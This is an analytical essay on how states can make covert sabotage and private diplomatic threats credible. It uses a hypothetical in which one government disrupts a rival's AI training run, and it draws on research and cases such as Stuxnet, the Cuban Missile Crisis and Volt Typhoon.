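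Carson and Yarhi-Milo open with Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as a sign that leaders have used covert action to convey intentions and coerce adversaries. From March 1969, American B-52s bombed North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia while the White House hid the raids from the American public and most of Congress. Hanoi could hardly miss the raids. It could also see that Nixon was extending the war into a neutral country when many Americans wanted to leave Vietnam, which exposed him to political trouble at home if the raids became public. All three mechanisms seem to have been present.

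But the bombing also had an ordinary military purpose, since the bases supplied attacks on American and South Vietnamese troops. A president might have ordered it for that reason alone, just as A might sabotage a run only to cause a delay. The bombing also did not persuade Hanoi. Seven months later, when Nixon ordered the nuclear alert, he was still looking for a way to move the Paris talks forward.

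### Cheaper than acting openly

O'Rourke accepts that covert action involves all three kinds of cost and risk. She objects that open action involves more of each, so a target might reasonably take secrecy as a sign of weakness.

O'Rourke goes through the mechanisms in turn. Covert interventions cost less than open ones, and the government doesn't have to justify the spending to the public. A leader who feared that sunk costs would commit him to a cause would do better to spend the money in secret. States also often choose covert methods to keep a conflict from escalating, as Carson himself has argued elsewhere. And a leader may hide an operation because he expects it to be unpopular and plans to drop it if the press finds out. O'Rourke quotes Richard Helms, a former director of central intelligence, who said covert actions were designed so that they "did not explode in the President's face".

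Her point about escalation is the most serious, because the signal in the example above depended on that risk. If a denial cuts the risk from 5% to 0.5%, the expected loss falls from 20 to 11, and it becomes worthwhile for the unresolved leader to imitate the resolved one. Researchers disagree about how much denials help. *Denying the Obvious* compares reactions to openly acknowledged attacks with reactions to attacks that are covert in name only, and finds that denials significantly reduce escalation. An earlier study by Pischedda and Cheon found no such effect. Carson told E-International Relations that when rivals help to keep each other's secrets, they make intervention less risky and so may encourage more of it. The lower risk also makes intervention weaker evidence of resolve.

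Carson and Yarhi-Milo reply that a target judges an action against the alternatives its sponsor really had. If domestic opposition or some other constraint has ruled out open force, covert action will look bold to the target, which will compare it with diplomacy or doing nothing.

O'Rourke tests this against her own count of American attempts at regime change during the Cold War, 66 of them covert and 6 overt. The small number of overt attempts would seem to support the reply, since it gave targets little reason to expect open intervention, but she finds that the reasons for it varied. The reply holds when the target was the Soviet Union or one of its allies in Eastern Europe, because American leaders immediately ruled out open intervention for fear of a third world war. In most of the other cases, though, they could have invaded but decided that the stakes were too low. They knew that an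 invasion of Guatemala in 1954, or of Chile in the years up to 1973, would have been more likely to succeed, and they still preferred the cheaper covert method.

In cases like Guatemala, a target could conclude from covert action both that the United States cared enough to mount a secret operation and that it didn't care enough to invade. In Eastern Europe only the first conclusion followed, because even a government that cared a great deal would have avoided open war with Moscow. Covert action is therefore the strongest evidence of resolve between states that are afraid to fight each other openly. If A and B both have nuclear weapons, B has little reason to take A's secrecy for indifference. But if B is weak and A could bomb its data centres without much fear of reprisal, B may well doubt A's resolve because A hasn't done so.

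O'Rourke doubts whether a covert intervention can convey anything beyond a willingness to act covertly. That doubt is a serious problem for a government that wants to threaten open war. It matters less to A, which threatens only to sabotage the next run as well. But B also has to believe that A will still be able to sabotage it.

### Cyber tools that lose their value in use

That ability is in doubt if A used a cyber operation, since B's engineers can close the security gap once they find it. This is one reason scholars have been sceptical about cyber coercion. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) cites Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan's influential 2017 study, *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, which largely concluded that cyber operations are less likely to coerce because they depart from the conditions Schelling set out. In another essay for Good Authority,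 published in 2021, Borghard and Jacquelyn Schneider warn that revealing a cyber capability can make it ineffective.

Borghard and Schneider also doubt that most cyber operations demand enough of the sender to show resolve. These operations usually look like spying or minor disruption, and the sender can't control when the victim discovers them. China reportedly broke into India's power grid during the border confrontation in the Galwan Valley, and some analysts took this as a warning to India not to escalate. If it was a warning, it seems to have arrived too late to matter. Borghard and Schneider add that players in war games often try to send cyber signals, but the intended recipients miss them or dismiss them as incidental.

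The Obama administration's response to Russian interference in the 2016 election shows how hard it is to judge such a signal. The Washington Post reported that American operators had planted code in sensitive systems where Russia was bound to find it. Carson thought it plausible that Moscow understood the message, but he was less sure that Moscow believed it. A single cyber operation seemed to him to take few resources, so any credibility would have had to come from risk. Russia might have seen a new level of American aggressiveness, or an empty gesture from a president about to leave office. Russia could also remove whatever code it found.

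States face the same trade-off with other secret weapons. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, find that governments in long peacetime rivalries are more likely to reveal a hidden capability when they could duplicate it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. A should keep quiet about its only way into B's systems, but if it has several, it can reveal one and lose it while still having access through the others. For the threat to work, B then has to believe that A has other ways in that B hasn't found.

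In principle, a state could deliberately disclose some of the software vulnerabilities that its cyber tools depend on, to show that it will accept a loss to be believed. This follows the logic of sunk costs. If a vulnerability is worth 15 to A, then by disclosing it A loses more than the 12 an unresolved leader would gain, but less than the 40 a resolved leader would gain.

But the two leaders may not value the way in equally. A leader who never intends to attack again has little use for it, so he loses little by giving it up. If it is worth only 5 to him, he will disclose it just as readily as the resolved leader, and B will learn nothing about A's resolve. Disclosure works better for vulnerabilities that any government would be sorry to lose, such as those it relies on for spying. Even then, B sees only what A was willing to give up and has to guess what A has left.

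Defense One (2020) describes a more public method, in which American officials told reporters about plans for information warfare against Russia's leaders and elites to discourage interference in that year's election. The government can't easily go back on such declarations. But they are credible because they are public, so they don't explain how a hidden signal could be credible.

### Pressure from an attack that the target never notices

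Vićić and colleagues avoid the difficulty differently. In their formal model, inspired by Stuxnet, the attack helps coerce the target only while the target doesn't know about it. The attack therefore can't show resolve, and public sanctions communicate the demand instead.

A wants B to abandon a programme. A is either good or bad at cyber operations, and B doesn't know which. The programme would be worth *V* to B if it succeeded, and its true chance of success is *b*. B can't observe *b* directly and sees only test results, which equal *b* if nobody has interfered and *b*/(γ + 1) after a cyber attack. The attack does no physical damage. A also threatens sanctions that would cost B an amount *S* if it refused to stop. B gives up if the programme no longer seems worth the sanctions.

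The interesting case is the one in which both kinds of A threaten sanctions but only a capable A attacks. If B were certain either way about an attack, it could correct its results. Because it isn't certain, it corrects them by too little when A has attacked and by too much when A hasn't. Writing *p* for the probability that A is not capable, Vićić and colleagues find that B gives up when its test result falls below

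*S* / (*V* × [*p* + (1 − *p*)(γ + 1)]).

Suppose that *V* is 100, *S* is 30 and an attack halves the results, so that γ is 1. If cyber attacks were impossible, B would give up whenever its chance of success was below 30%. The table shows what happens when attacks are possible.

| B's belief that A is not capable (*p*) | B gives up if not attacked and its true chance is below | B gives up if attacked and its true chance is below |
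|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 55% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 16% | 32% |

An attack that B doesn't expect is very effective. In the top row, B abandons a programme with an even chance of success because the attack makes the chance look like one in four. As B grows more suspicious, A's benefit shrinks towards nothing, but A has to keep attacking because B would otherwise read its own undistorted results too optimistically. If A can't mount such attacks, it is worse off in every row than if nobody could, because B allows for sabotage that isn't happening.

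The calculation wrongly leaves B's estimate of *p* unchanged after a poor result, even though a poor result is evidence of an attack. If B starts by treating every chance of success as equally likely, Bayes' rule lowers the 40% in the middle row to 36%. That is still above 30%, so the main finding holds in a weaker form.

The history fits the model only in part. At Natanz, Iran's enrichment plant, engineers might have expected up to 10% of centrifuges to fail, and the actual rate may have exceeded 20%. Iranian officials blamed their own people and dismissed scientists. Vićić and colleagues suggest that these doubts made Iran readier to negotiate, and they point to secret talks with the United States that were developing by late 2010. But researchers identified Stuxnet that same year, and Iran didn't sign the nuclear agreement until 2015, long after it knew why the centrifuges had failed.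 Vićić and colleagues reply that the talks had gathered their own momentum, and they admit that nobody can know what would have happened without the attack. Sanctions alone might explain the result.

Iran's later conduct fits better. It immediately accused Israel after a fire at Natanz in 2020. After a blackout there in 2021, its foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, promised more advanced centrifuges and said the attack would strengthen Iran's negotiating position. A government that suspects sabotage has less reason to doubt its scientists.

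A could use this mechanism against B only if B's leaders blamed their own engineers for the lost weeks and an open penalty, such as sanctions, was already making the programme expensive. A could not also privately admit responsibility, because B would regain confidence in the programme as soon as it learned that A had caused the failures.

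## Why a threat made only in private can be believed

Suppose A leaves B's systems alone and only makes a threat. Its ambassador tells B's foreign minister in private that B must stop its training run by 1 March or A will stop it. B now knows who is making the demand and what the demand is, which it could not learn from a broken training run. But A gave up almost nothing by sending the ambassador, so a government that was bluffing could have done the same.

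Economists call a purely private threat cheap talk, because sending it requires no sacrifice and does not bind the sender. Three political scientists, Shuhei Kurizaki, Anne Sartori and Robert Trager, argue that cheap talk can work between rivals, although the classic view holds that it is worthless. Kurizaki argues that the target may give in even if it does not find the threat very credible. Sartori and Trager look for reasons why a bluffer would keep quiet.

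### A quiet way to give in

Models of audience costs usually consider only the public of the leader who makes the threat. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) also considers the target's public, which would see its leader give in to an open threat. A public threat is therefore more believable than a private one but harder to obey. Kurizaki concludes that a private threat can be as compelling as a public one even though its credibility is limited.

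Suppose, using invented numbers, that B loses 8 by abandoning the run, another 6 in humiliation if everyone knows that a threat made it do so, and 20 if it refuses and A carries out the threat. B should give in to a private threat if it thinks the chance that A will act is above 40% (8/20), but to a public threat only if it thinks the chance is above 70% (14/20). If B would be 60% sure that A will act after a public threat but only 45% sure after a private one, it should give in only to the private threat.

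The argument depends on B having taken A fairly seriously beforehand. As Trager summarises Kurizaki's result, a private threat does not raise the target's estimate of the chance that the threatener will act, but it doesn't reduce that estimate to zero. If B thought the chance was 10% before the ambassador arrived, it has no reason to change that estimate after he leaves. The visit adds a clear demand and a discreet way to meet it.

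B must also be able to hide its concession. It could call off a training run and blame the hardware, for example, but people would notice if it evacuated a disputed island. If the threat itself has an even chance of leaking, B must include half the humiliation of a public concession in its calculation, and the 40% in the example rises to 55%. If B's leader controls the press and fears nobody at home, secrecy spares him little humiliation, so A may as well make the threat publicly, which is more credible.

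### The price of a bluff

Sartori (2002), in *The Might of the Pen*, argues that private threats can be believable because states want to be believed in later disputes. She models diplomacy as cheap talk in a repeated game, with different interests at stake each time. A state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate for a while and is less likely to get what it wants. Because it has this much to lose, a state threatens only when it means it, which gives the target a reason to believe the threat even without audience costs at home.

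Suppose that a bluff would gain A 10. Half the time B calls the bluff, and A then loses 30 in later dealings because nobody trusts its word. How much that loss matters today depends on how much A's leaders care about the future. If they give future losses a weight of 0.8, the expected cost of bluffing is

0.5 × 30 × 0.8 = 12,

which is more than 10, so honesty pays. With a weight of 0.5 the expected cost is 7.5, and bluffing pays. The two are equal at a weight of two-thirds.

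That weight is lower when both sides believe the contest is decisive. If A's leaders think that the first country to build a sufficiently powerful AI will dominate the others for good, they have little reason to care whether B trusts them ten years from now. Sartori does not make this claim; it is extrapolated from the arithmetic. B might still believe that A will act, because A has so much at stake, but that belief would come from B's own view of A's interests and not from anything the ambassador said.

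Secrecy can also weaken the mechanism. When B calls a private bluff, B may be the only witness, and if it tells other governments, A can deny having made the threat. If the damage is confined to A's dealings with B and comes to 15 instead of 30, the expected loss falls to 6 even at a weight of 0.8, and bluffing is worthwhile for A.

A state that wants to keep its reputation must sometimes admit that it will not fight. In one of Sartori's examples, President Johnson distinguished in 1968 between American interests in Berlin and those in Czechoslovakia, which the Soviet Union invaded that August. An empty threat over Czechoslovakia could have given the United States a reputation for bluffing and made its commitment to Berlin less believable.

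Scholars disagree about whether governments judge one another in this way. Trager cites several critics, including Jonathan Mercer, but thinks the diplomatic record shows that states do care about a reputation for keeping their commitments. He objects that reputation cannot explain some cases in which private words were believed, such as the noncommittal message that Germany sent Russia in 1876.

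### Threats that make enemies

Russia had asked that autumn what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. According to a Russian diplomat, his government gave up the idea of declaring war on Austria because of Bismarck's warning. Trager explains Russia's reaction with an argument that can be set out in three premises:

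1. A target that believes a threat may do more than refuse. It may arm, look for new allies, strike first or make trouble for the threatener elsewhere.
2. These reactions hurt the threatener even if it later backs down.
3. A state will therefore risk them only over something it cares about.

Germany's great fear was that Russia would ally with France, which Germany had defeated five years earlier. Bismarck wrote in a circular that even a tacit threat might drive the tsar into alliances that would be very bad for both countries. The Russians knew he saw this danger, so when he sent the message anyway, they could infer that Austria mattered to him.

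Trager compares this with a job interview. An applicant can easily lie about his experience, but he is unlikely to claim that he can fly a plane if the airline will then put him in the cockpit. The lie would get him into trouble only if the airline believed it.

In A's case, suppose there is a 60% chance that B gives in and a 40% chance that it refuses, finishes the run and allies with A's main rival, and that A would lose 12 from the alliance. A leader who would lose only 6 from the run itself expects to lose 7.2 by making the threat (0.4 × (6 + 12)), so he keeps quiet. A leader who would lose 20 from the run expects to lose 12.8 by making the threat (0.4 × (20 + 12)), which is better than a certain loss of 20. Only the second leader sends his ambassador, so B learns from the visit how much A cares. If A would lose only 2 from the alliance, both leaders would make the threat and B would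 learn nothing from it, while if A would lose 40, neither leader would make it.

In Trager's example, the target initially sees a 14% chance that the threatener would fight. A private threat raises this to 31%, and silence lowers it to zero. So even a successful private threat may leave the target thinking that the other side is probably bluffing. The exact figures deserve little weight because they don't follow from the inputs printed in the article. With those inputs, the threatener's payoff would be at most 0.35 from a war and 0.4 from letting the matter drop, so it would never fight.

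The mechanism fails when making a threat carries too little risk, for instance because the target is almost certain to concede or can do nothing harmful in return. It can also fail when making a threat is too dangerous, since a state that fully intends to attack may say nothing to catch its target unprepared. Trager suggests that if Israel had threatened to bomb Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 unless construction stopped, Iraq would most likely have readied its air defences and carried on building. Israel attacked without warning. In other cases, the target of a surprise attack would have given in if it had known what was coming. Trager calls the resulting wars "diplomatically avoidable".

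A has the same problem if it threatens to sabotage the run. The ambassador's warning gives B a reason to search its systems and guard its data centres, and by March A may no longer be able to carry out the threat. A would do better to threaten something that B can't prevent by preparing.

Trager also acknowledges that his model always allows another outcome, in which the target treats everything it hears as noise. Economists have shown that cheap talk conveys nothing between two players if one always gains exactly what the other loses. Private threats can be informative because A and B would both rather avoid a fight, but that shared interest matters less the more each sees the race as one that only one of them can survive.

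### Giving ground on something else

States usually have more than one dispute at a time, which can make private words more believable. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) begins with President Kennedy's meeting with Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961. The two countries were still negotiating over Laos, but when Kennedy pressed his case on Berlin, he said that they were not talking about Laos. Because he cared less about Laos, he could be more convincing about Berlin.

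In Trager's numerical example, the dispute covers two issues, and the target thinks there is a 60% chance that the other side would fight over each one. If the other side says that the first issue is worth a war and the second isn't, the target becomes certain that it would fight over the first. A state that cared only about the second issue would not say this, because it would be giving up what it wanted. If the other side says that both issues are worth a war, the target's belief that it would fight unless it got both rises from 36% to 69%. This claim is less convincing because a state that would fight over neither issue also makes it.

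This suggests that A's ambassador should tell B what A does not insist on. If A tells B that it will drop its complaints about tariffs and chip smuggling but not about the training run, B has more reason to believe what A says about the run. The advantage disappears if B never thought that A cared about tariffs.

A target can also learn about a state's resolve from the size of its demand. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, argues that a state that asks for a lot may lose a smaller concession it could have had without a fight. A less resolved state may prefer to ask for less. If B would probably have agreed to cap the size of its runs, A risks losing that cap by demanding a complete halt, and B can treat A's willingness to take the risk as some evidence of its resolve.

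### How the White House read Soviet words over Berlin

These arguments concern what a rational government could infer. In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) examined what the White House did infer during the Berlin Crisis of 1958–63, which began when Khrushchev demanded that the Western powers withdraw their troops from West Berlin. They digitised more than 18,000 declassified documents covering private statements, public statements and the White House's assessments of Soviet resolve. They then used statistical learning, in which a computer finds patterns in large amounts of data, to examine how those assessments changed with what the Soviets did, said in public and said in private.

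Material actions had the greatest influence on the White House's assessments of resolve, followed by private statements and then public ones. Katagiri and Min attribute the difference between private and public statements to noise. Officials receive far more information than they can use, and public statements contain more that is irrelevant to what the other side will do. A private message is more precise, even though the sender seems to risk nothing by sending it.

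The ranking counts against the simple version of the classic doubt, in which private words should count for least, but it doesn't show that private words would be enough alone. The Soviet demand was public from the start, so officials who received a private message about Berlin already knew what Moscow wanted, and they were also watching its troops. B may have neither advantage when A's ambassador arrives. The ranking also comes from one crisis between one pair of rivals, so it is unclear how far it would hold elsewhere. The Soviets may have kept private messages for their more serious moments, in which case the timing might explain some of the effect. Finally, the White House's assessments record what officials believed about Soviet resolve, not what they were willing to concede.

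Ordinary citizens, by contrast, seem to find public threats slightly more believable than private ones. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* describes a survey experiment in which 1,203 Americans judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Both kinds of threat raised their estimates, and public threats raised them slightly more. But the respondents were given only a description of a private threat, while an official receives the threat itself, often from someone he has dealt with for years.

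### Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin, 27 October 1962

The best-known private threat of the Cold War came on the twelfth day of the Cuban Missile Crisis. That day a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. In the evening Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, alone in his Justice Department office.

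Both men wrote accounts within days, Dobrynin in a cable to Moscow that night and Kennedy in a memorandum to the secretary of state, Dean Rusk. The accounts agree on most of what a coercive message needs. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had to remove its missile bases from Cuba, that Washington wanted a commitment the next day, and that the United States was prepared to destroy the bases if they stayed. Kennedy wrote that he told Dobrynin this was a statement of fact and not an ultimatum. Dobrynin also reported that Kennedy denied it was an ultimatum, and he described the call for an answer by Sunday as a request.

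Setting a deadline was also risky. Trager notes that President Kennedy had foreseen during the crisis that if he threatened to destroy the missiles in four days, the Soviets might threaten to act in three. His brother Robert gave Moscow only a day, which left it less time to prepare a countermove but also less time to think.

The records differ most over what the United States offered. In public, President Kennedy would promise only not to invade Cuba. Khrushchev had also asked him to withdraw the American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Dobrynin reported that Robert Kennedy saw no insuperable difficulty about the Jupiters, but said that the withdrawal would take four or five months and that the president could say nothing about it in public. According to *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir, he insisted that there could be no deal but added that the president expected the missiles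 to be gone soon after the crisis. The book was edited by Theodore Sorensen, the president's former speechwriter. In 1989 Sorensen admitted that Robert Kennedy's diary had treated the Jupiters as part of the bargain and that he had cut this out. When Dobrynin brought a letter from Khrushchev that put the understanding in writing, Robert Kennedy gave it back.

Accounts of the threat also differ. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that Kennedy had warned of the American military seizing power. In Dobrynin's cable, Kennedy said only that some generals and others were itching for a fight. If the cable is right, a fairly ordinary warning had become more alarming by the time Khrushchev wrote it down. A private message leaves no public text the two sides can check.

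Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles. It is uncertain how much the meeting influenced his decision. Using Soviet records, the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that Khrushchev had already proposed a retreat to his colleagues when Dobrynin's report reached them, though the report made an answer seem more urgent. American military moves also backed up Kennedy's words. Ships were stopping traffic to Cuba, nuclear bombers were on alert and an invasion force was assembling in the south-eastern United States.

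The case fits Kurizaki's argument in an unexpected way, because secrecy mainly protected the Kennedys, who could make a concession without admitting it to voters or to Turkey and the other NATO allies. It did little to spare the target, since Khrushchev had to announce his retreat on the radio and the United States photographed the missiles as they left. The secret concession was also an assurance, which Khrushchev had to accept on Robert Kennedy's word. The United States kept its promise, removing the Jupiters by the end of April 1963.

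### If the secret gets out

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) studies how private messages work when there is a small chance of a leak. Its model concerns reassurance, not threats, so it bears on the promise to leave B alone if B stops, which A attaches to its demand.

In the model, members of two groups meet repeatedly, and at each meeting both sides choose between peace and attack. Most players prefer peace only if they expect the other side to keep it too. Each player remembers one earlier encounter, possibly wrongly. Some groups are hostile and always attack. Before they choose, one side can accept a loss to send the other a private reassurance.

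Gyarmathy and Lukyanov set the value of mutual peace at 1 and of mutual conflict at 0. Attacking a peaceful opponent is worth *g*, which is less than 1, and being attacked while keeping the peace costs ℓ. A player keeps the peace if he thinks the chance that the other side will do so is at least

ℓ / (1 + ℓ − *g*).

If ℓ is 1 and *g* is 0.5, for example, the listener must be at least 67% sure. In equilibrium, a reassurance raises his confidence only to this threshold, because hostile groups sometimes send the same message.

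As long as the messages stay private, they make conflict less likely to begin but don't affect how long it lasts. Even a small chance of a leak changes this, because later players can then see whether an earlier reassurance worked. Everyone may settle into permanent peace after a leaked success, because they come to trust such messages, or into permanent distrust after a leaked failure. Under some conditions both outcomes are possible, and leaked failures can also make conflicts last longer. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov therefore prefer private channels unless the public can be relied on to respond to one visible success with lasting trust.

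If B stopped its run and A carried out the sabotage anyway, a leak would warn other governments not to trust the same promise. If A kept its word, a leak might give it a record of restraint that it could not build in secret. But the model leaves out the humiliation that matters to Kurizaki, and the timing of a leak is important for a threat. The bargain over the Jupiters came out gradually over many years, too late to stop either leader from making concessions. If the press had reported A's demand in February, B's leaders would have had to decide in front of their own public whether to obey it by 1 March.

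## Linking a private demand to an operation nobody acknowledges

A can sabotage B's run and then have its ambassador bring up the failure in private. The failure shows B that somebody could get into its systems and was willing to spend some resources and take some risk to do so. The ambassador makes clear who is making the demand, what it is and what conditions are attached. B may then both understand and believe the message, provided that it connects the failure with what the ambassador said.

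A can make that connection by private acknowledgement, admitting responsibility to B alone or at least hinting at it.

### Why an attacker would own up

Poznansky and Perkoski (2016), in *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace*, distinguish two kinds of secrecy. While a state prepares and carries out a cyber attack, it practically has to hide it, because a victim who knew the details could fix the vulnerability. Afterwards, secrecy is a political choice. The state can deny the attack or say nothing, admit it to everyone, or admit it only to the victim, through a private message or a recognisable signature in the attack. In a later study, which UConn Today's *Claiming Credit for Cyberattacks* describes as one of the first on the subject, they called such admissions voluntary attribution.

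They expect an attacker's decision to admit or deny an operation to depend largely on whether it needs the victim to do anything. China denied involvement when hackers stole the records of millions of American federal employees. The theft succeeded without any change in American behaviour, so an admission would have gained China nothing, and the hackers might have lost their access. A state that wants to coerce its victim has a reason to reveal its role, because the victim will take threats of future attacks more seriously if it knows who carried out the last one.

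A public admission also impresses bystanders, so it is better for building a general reputation. If A admits the sabotage only to B, it gives up most of that benefit and will have to prove itself again to the next government it wants to coerce. But a private admission lets B concede without losing face and reduces the pressure on B to retaliate.

This account of the incentives is plausible but hard to test. Perkoski and Poznansky, in *U.S. Cyber Command Targeted Russian Operatives to Deter Election Meddling*, knew of only a handful of cases in which a state had deliberately claimed a cyber operation and told the target what it wanted. There may be many more, since both sides have reasons to hide a private admission. If a victim says it doesn't know who attacked it, outsiders can't tell whether that is true.

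An admission might also be false. Poznansky and Perkoski point out that terrorist groups often compete to claim the same attack. Large training runs fail often enough that A could wait for a bad hardware failure and claim to have caused it. B should therefore look for evidence an impostor could not supply, such as a correct prediction of the next failure or a fact about the last one that B has kept secret.

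### From a hint to an admission

Private acknowledgement can be more or less explicit. The wording in this table is invented.

| Form | What A's ambassador says | What B learns | What A can still deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | "My government worries about projects like yours. I hear you have had some bad luck." | A knows about the failure, dislikes the project and may be responsible. | Almost everything. A could have picked up the news from a contact in the industry. |
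| Conditional statement | "If you start another run of that size, you should expect it to fail as well." | What A wants B to avoid, and what will follow if B goes ahead. B will probably infer that A caused the last failure. | Having caused the last failure. A can say it was predicting trouble, though B is unlikely to believe it. |
| Explicit admission | "We stopped your run in January. We will stop the next one too, unless you end the programme." | The sender, the demand and the penalty. | Nothing to B. In public A can still deny the conversation, unless B recorded it. |

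How explicit A needs to be depends on what B already suspects. A hint may be enough to confirm A's role if B's investigators have traced the intrusion to A, but it may sound like gossip if they have blamed a faulty switch.

A conditional statement is useful because it concerns only the future, and B doesn't strictly need A to admit causing the last run's failure to decide what to do about the next run. But a state that had nothing to do with the failure could make the same statement, so B still needs some evidence that A can carry out the threat.

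An explicit admission could also set a precedent. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that if states refuse to admit covert acts, those acts can't count as evidence of the state practice that forms customary international law. If A's admission became public, other governments might cite it to justify sabotaging A's own training runs.

Occasionally a coercer can make its demand without revealing who it is. Before the release of *The Interview*, a film about North Korea, a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace hacked Sony and demanded that the studio withdraw it. North Korea, the main suspect, denied involvement. Poznansky and Perkoski judge that the coercion partly succeeded, in part because Sony knew the hackers had its emails and financial records. They call this cyber blackmail, and it works because the blackmailer already has the means to do harm and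 can prove it by releasing a sample. The method would be less useful to a coercer threatening future sabotage. The target would also have little reason to trust an anonymous group's promise to leave it alone.

### Before, during or after the operation

If A delivers its demand before the operation, B will already have an explanation when the run fails, and A may never need to admit anything. But A has to keep the threat general, and B may still search its systems and stop the attack. B will then probably conclude that A was bluffing.

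If A sends the message while the disruption continues, B can more easily test A's promise by suspending the run and seeing whether the trouble stops. This is risky for A because its code or agent may still be in place when the ambassador delivers the message, and B's engineers will then know there is something to find.

Sending the message after the operation carries the least risk, because A has already done what it set out to do. But by then B may have repaired the damage and settled on another explanation, and the longer A waits, the more its claim will look like an attempt to take credit for an accident.

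A could reduce these problems by stating a general demand beforehand and mentioning the failure only after the run has stopped. B would then hear the same demand from the same ambassador both times, and the ambassador would have to say less the second time.

### The Geneva meeting of December 2024

The best-documented recent case of a hint involves Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) reports that the group began breaking into communications, transport, government and other infrastructure on Guam and the American mainland in mid-2021. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure* reports that the hackers spent 300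 days inside the American electric grid in 2023.

On 10 April 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a half-day meeting in Geneva in December 2024 between Chinese officials and the outgoing Biden administration. Nate Fick, the ambassador-at-large for cyberspace, led the American side, according to CPO Magazine. The Americans explained how dangerous the intrusions were and said that they could be seen as an act of war. They also wanted to convey that they doubted China's leaders knew the full extent of the hacking, according to the summary of the report in heise online's *Volt Typhoon*.

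Wang Lei, a senior cyber official in China's foreign ministry, then indicated that the intrusions resulted from American military backing for Taiwan. Neither he nor his colleagues directly said that China was responsible, according to the Journal passage quoted in *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (Paganini, 2025). A former official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" but said that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan (extract in Schneier, 2025, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*). The Americans were startled because they were used to Chinese officials blaming a criminal group or accusing the United States of having an overactive imagination (Benton Institute, *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*).

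Wang's reported remark was a strong hint, because an official who explains why his country's rival was attacked comes close to admitting responsibility. The table compares the remark with the five parts of a coercive message.

| Part of the message | What the Americans could take from the meeting |
|---|---|
| Sender | Fairly clear. Most of the delegation concluded that the Chinese government was responsible. |
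| Demand | Partly clear. It concerned Taiwan, but the reports do not mention a specific request. |
| Deadline | None reported. |
| If the United States refuses | Implied. The hackers already had access to infrastructure that they could disrupt. |
| If the United States complies | Nothing reported. China did not offer to withdraw from the networks. |

The demand is the most puzzling part. American officials thought China wanted to scare the United States out of joining a war over Taiwan. That would be deterrence, and it would need no deadline. But Wang reportedly complained about existing American support for Taiwan and may have wanted it to end, which would be compellence. Washington could satisfy the first demand and defy the second by staying out of a war while continuing to arm Taiwan.

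Even this much understanding depended on what the Americans already knew. They had publicly blamed China for the intrusions, their own agencies had worked out what the access was for, and Beijing's claim to Taiwan was public. They had also raised the subject themselves. B knows far less about A's purposes, so it would learn less from a similar hint.

It is also uncertain how deliberate the message was. The Journal quoted Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, who thought an official would probably acknowledge the intrusions, even in private, only on instructions from the top. If he was right, the remark showed that China's leaders knew about the intrusions, which Americans had doubted. But Wang was replying to an accusation, and he might have meant only that the United States had brought its troubles on itself.

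The account rests entirely on current and former American officials whom the Journal did not name. The articles that followed mostly repeat its report, so they don't corroborate it. China rejected the story the next day, according to Global Times' *'Distortion of facts'* (2025), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on U.S. Media's Distorted and False Report* (2025) calls it "complete disinformation". The denial is weak evidence either way, because a government that had hinted in private would probably still deny it in public.

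Later events made China's capability more credible. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports new research on a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. That timescale means the hackers were already at work when the delegations met. It is impossible to say whether the warning has influenced Washington, since the United States has not had to decide whether to fight for Taiwan.

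### Syria in 2007 and Russia in 2016 and 2018

Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in September 2007 but did not publicly admit the strike until 2018. According to press reports, though, soon after the strike its prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked his Turkish counterpart, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, to pass a message to Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The message was that Israel would not accept another reactor, but that it planned no further attack and would keep quiet if Syria did.

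The strike was brute force, since it removed the reactor whatever Assad decided. In the reported message, Israel asked him not to rebuild or retaliate and told him what he would get in return. Syria did not retaliate, as Carson's argument about saving face would predict. But Assad had other reasons for restraint. Israel was much stronger, and a public quarrel would have drawn attention to Syria's undeclared reactor. He also had less to give up than B would, because the bombs had already destroyed the disputed reactor.

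In 2016 the United States warned Russia privately, but without an operation that Russia could connect to the warning. In December, President Obama told reporters that he had spoken to President Putin in September about Russian interference in the election, told him to "cut it out" and warned of serious consequences. Putin could hardly have mistaken the sender or the demand, but the penalty was vague. Obama said he saw no further tampering with the election process after that. But WikiLeaks kept publishing stolen Democratic emails until the election, so the warning worked only in part, if at all.

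Before the 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command, the American military's cyber force, warned individual Russian operatives in direct messages that Americans had identified them and were tracking their work. Perkoski and Poznansky argue that this did more than a vague threat of retaliation could, because the messages themselves showed that the United States could find them. Only unnamed officials described the operation to the New York Times, and they would not say how Cyber Command had delivered the messages. The newspaper reported that the United States limited the operation partly for fear that Russia might respond by attacking the power grid.

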